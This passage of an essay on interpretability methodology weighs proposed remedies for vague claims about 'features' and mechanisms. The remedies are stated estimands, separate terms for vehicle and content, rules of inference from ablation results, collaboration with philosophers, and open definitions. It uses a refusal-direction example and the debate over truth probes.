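Joshi and colleagues want researchers to specify the quantity they are trying to estimate (the estimand), the interventions they allow, and the alternative explanations their evidence can't rule out. In the refusal example, the researchers would report how accurately they could predict refusal, that they hadn't intervened, and that several directions fit the data equally well.

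How many alternatives researchers need to rule out depends on their purpose. A classifier that detects refusals can use any direction that separates them from other answers, as long as the data stay similar. To edit a single piece of knowledge, however, researchers need to find the individual element that holds it.

This proposal would probably have prevented the mistake in the circuit comparison, because stating the kind of ablation would have exposed the mismatch. It would have helped less with the GPT-2 dispute, because both groups clearly reported how far the logit gap moved and how often the answer changed, but disagreed about which number mattered.

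### Using separate words

Williams and colleagues recommend separate words for the vehicle and the content of a representation, and some researchers already say "latent" for a unit of a sparse autoencoder. This repair takes the least work because it requires no new experiments, but the habit is hard to keep up, and even Leask and colleagues sometimes slipped back into "features". It also solves only part of the problem. In the refusal example, a and b are both internal items that carry information, so calling them vehicles wouldn't tell readers which one the model's refusal depends on.

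### Rules of inference

Hu and colleagues propose principles for moving from a result to a claim about a mechanism. They ask researchers to show that a model uses the information found in it, then to work out what role a component plays, how the components depend on each other, and which parts of the explanation hold under other conditions. They also ask researchers to consider at every step how much the result depends on the way they measured it.

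Researchers who show that a component affects a behavior can easily go on to claim what the component does without noticing the extra step. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region disrupts a bird's song immediately, but after permanent damage to that region the song recovers. The sudden change disturbs other parts of the circuit, so the immediate effect doesn't reliably show what the region does.

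Setting b to 0 in the refusal example has a similar limitation, because it stops the refusal whether b represents a judgement that the request is harmful or an instruction to begin with "Sorry". A researcher could tell these apart by changing b and asking the model whether the request is harmful. The change should affect the answer if b represents the judgement, but probably not if it represents only the instruction.

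The principles help researchers find gaps in an argument, but they don't specify how much evidence would close them. Hu and colleagues support the principles with examples from neuroscience and interpretability, but don't test whether researchers who follow them reach more reliable conclusions.

### Working with philosophers

Williams and colleagues also recommend closer collaboration with philosophers, including joint supervision of students and placements for philosophers in interpretability labs. They give the example of probes that could tell true statements from false ones. Some researchers presented such a probe as a way to extract a model's beliefs. The philosophers Levinstein and Herrmann objected that the probes generalised poorly and that a state counts as a belief only if the system uses it. Marks and Tegmark then built new datasets and used interventions to test whether the model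 used the information.

Philosophy improved experiments in this case, which concerns the same gap between decoding and use. But Belinkov and other NLP researchers had already warned about that gap, so knowing the older literature better might have had the same effect. There is less evidence that philosophers have changed how people use "feature". Williams pointed out its double meaning in 2024, and papers from 2026 still define it both ways.

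### Leaving the terms open

Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that it was "probably important to not prematurely attach to a definition" of "feature". This advice has held up fairly well. If the field had defined features as one-dimensional directions, the circles for days of the week would not have counted as features, and researchers might have had less reason to look for them. A definition of "circuit" limited to neurons and the weights between them would have excluded the work on attention heads. An official definition could commit researchers to the wrong units when they don't yet know which ones best explain a network.

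But none of the repairs requires the whole field to agree on a definition. Elhage and colleagues said which of their three definitions they had in mind. A researcher can likewise write that "feature" in a particular paper means a latent whose effects nobody has tested, and leave others free to use the word differently. Hu and colleagues build this openness into their method by treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis. Readers still have to check what the word means in each paper, but a stated definition lets them do so.

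The argument for waiting is weaker for "mechanistic", because experiments may reveal better candidates for features but are unlikely to settle whether a linear probe counts as mechanistic. Researchers can avoid that dispute by saying that they trained a probe, ablated a head or traced a path from input to output.
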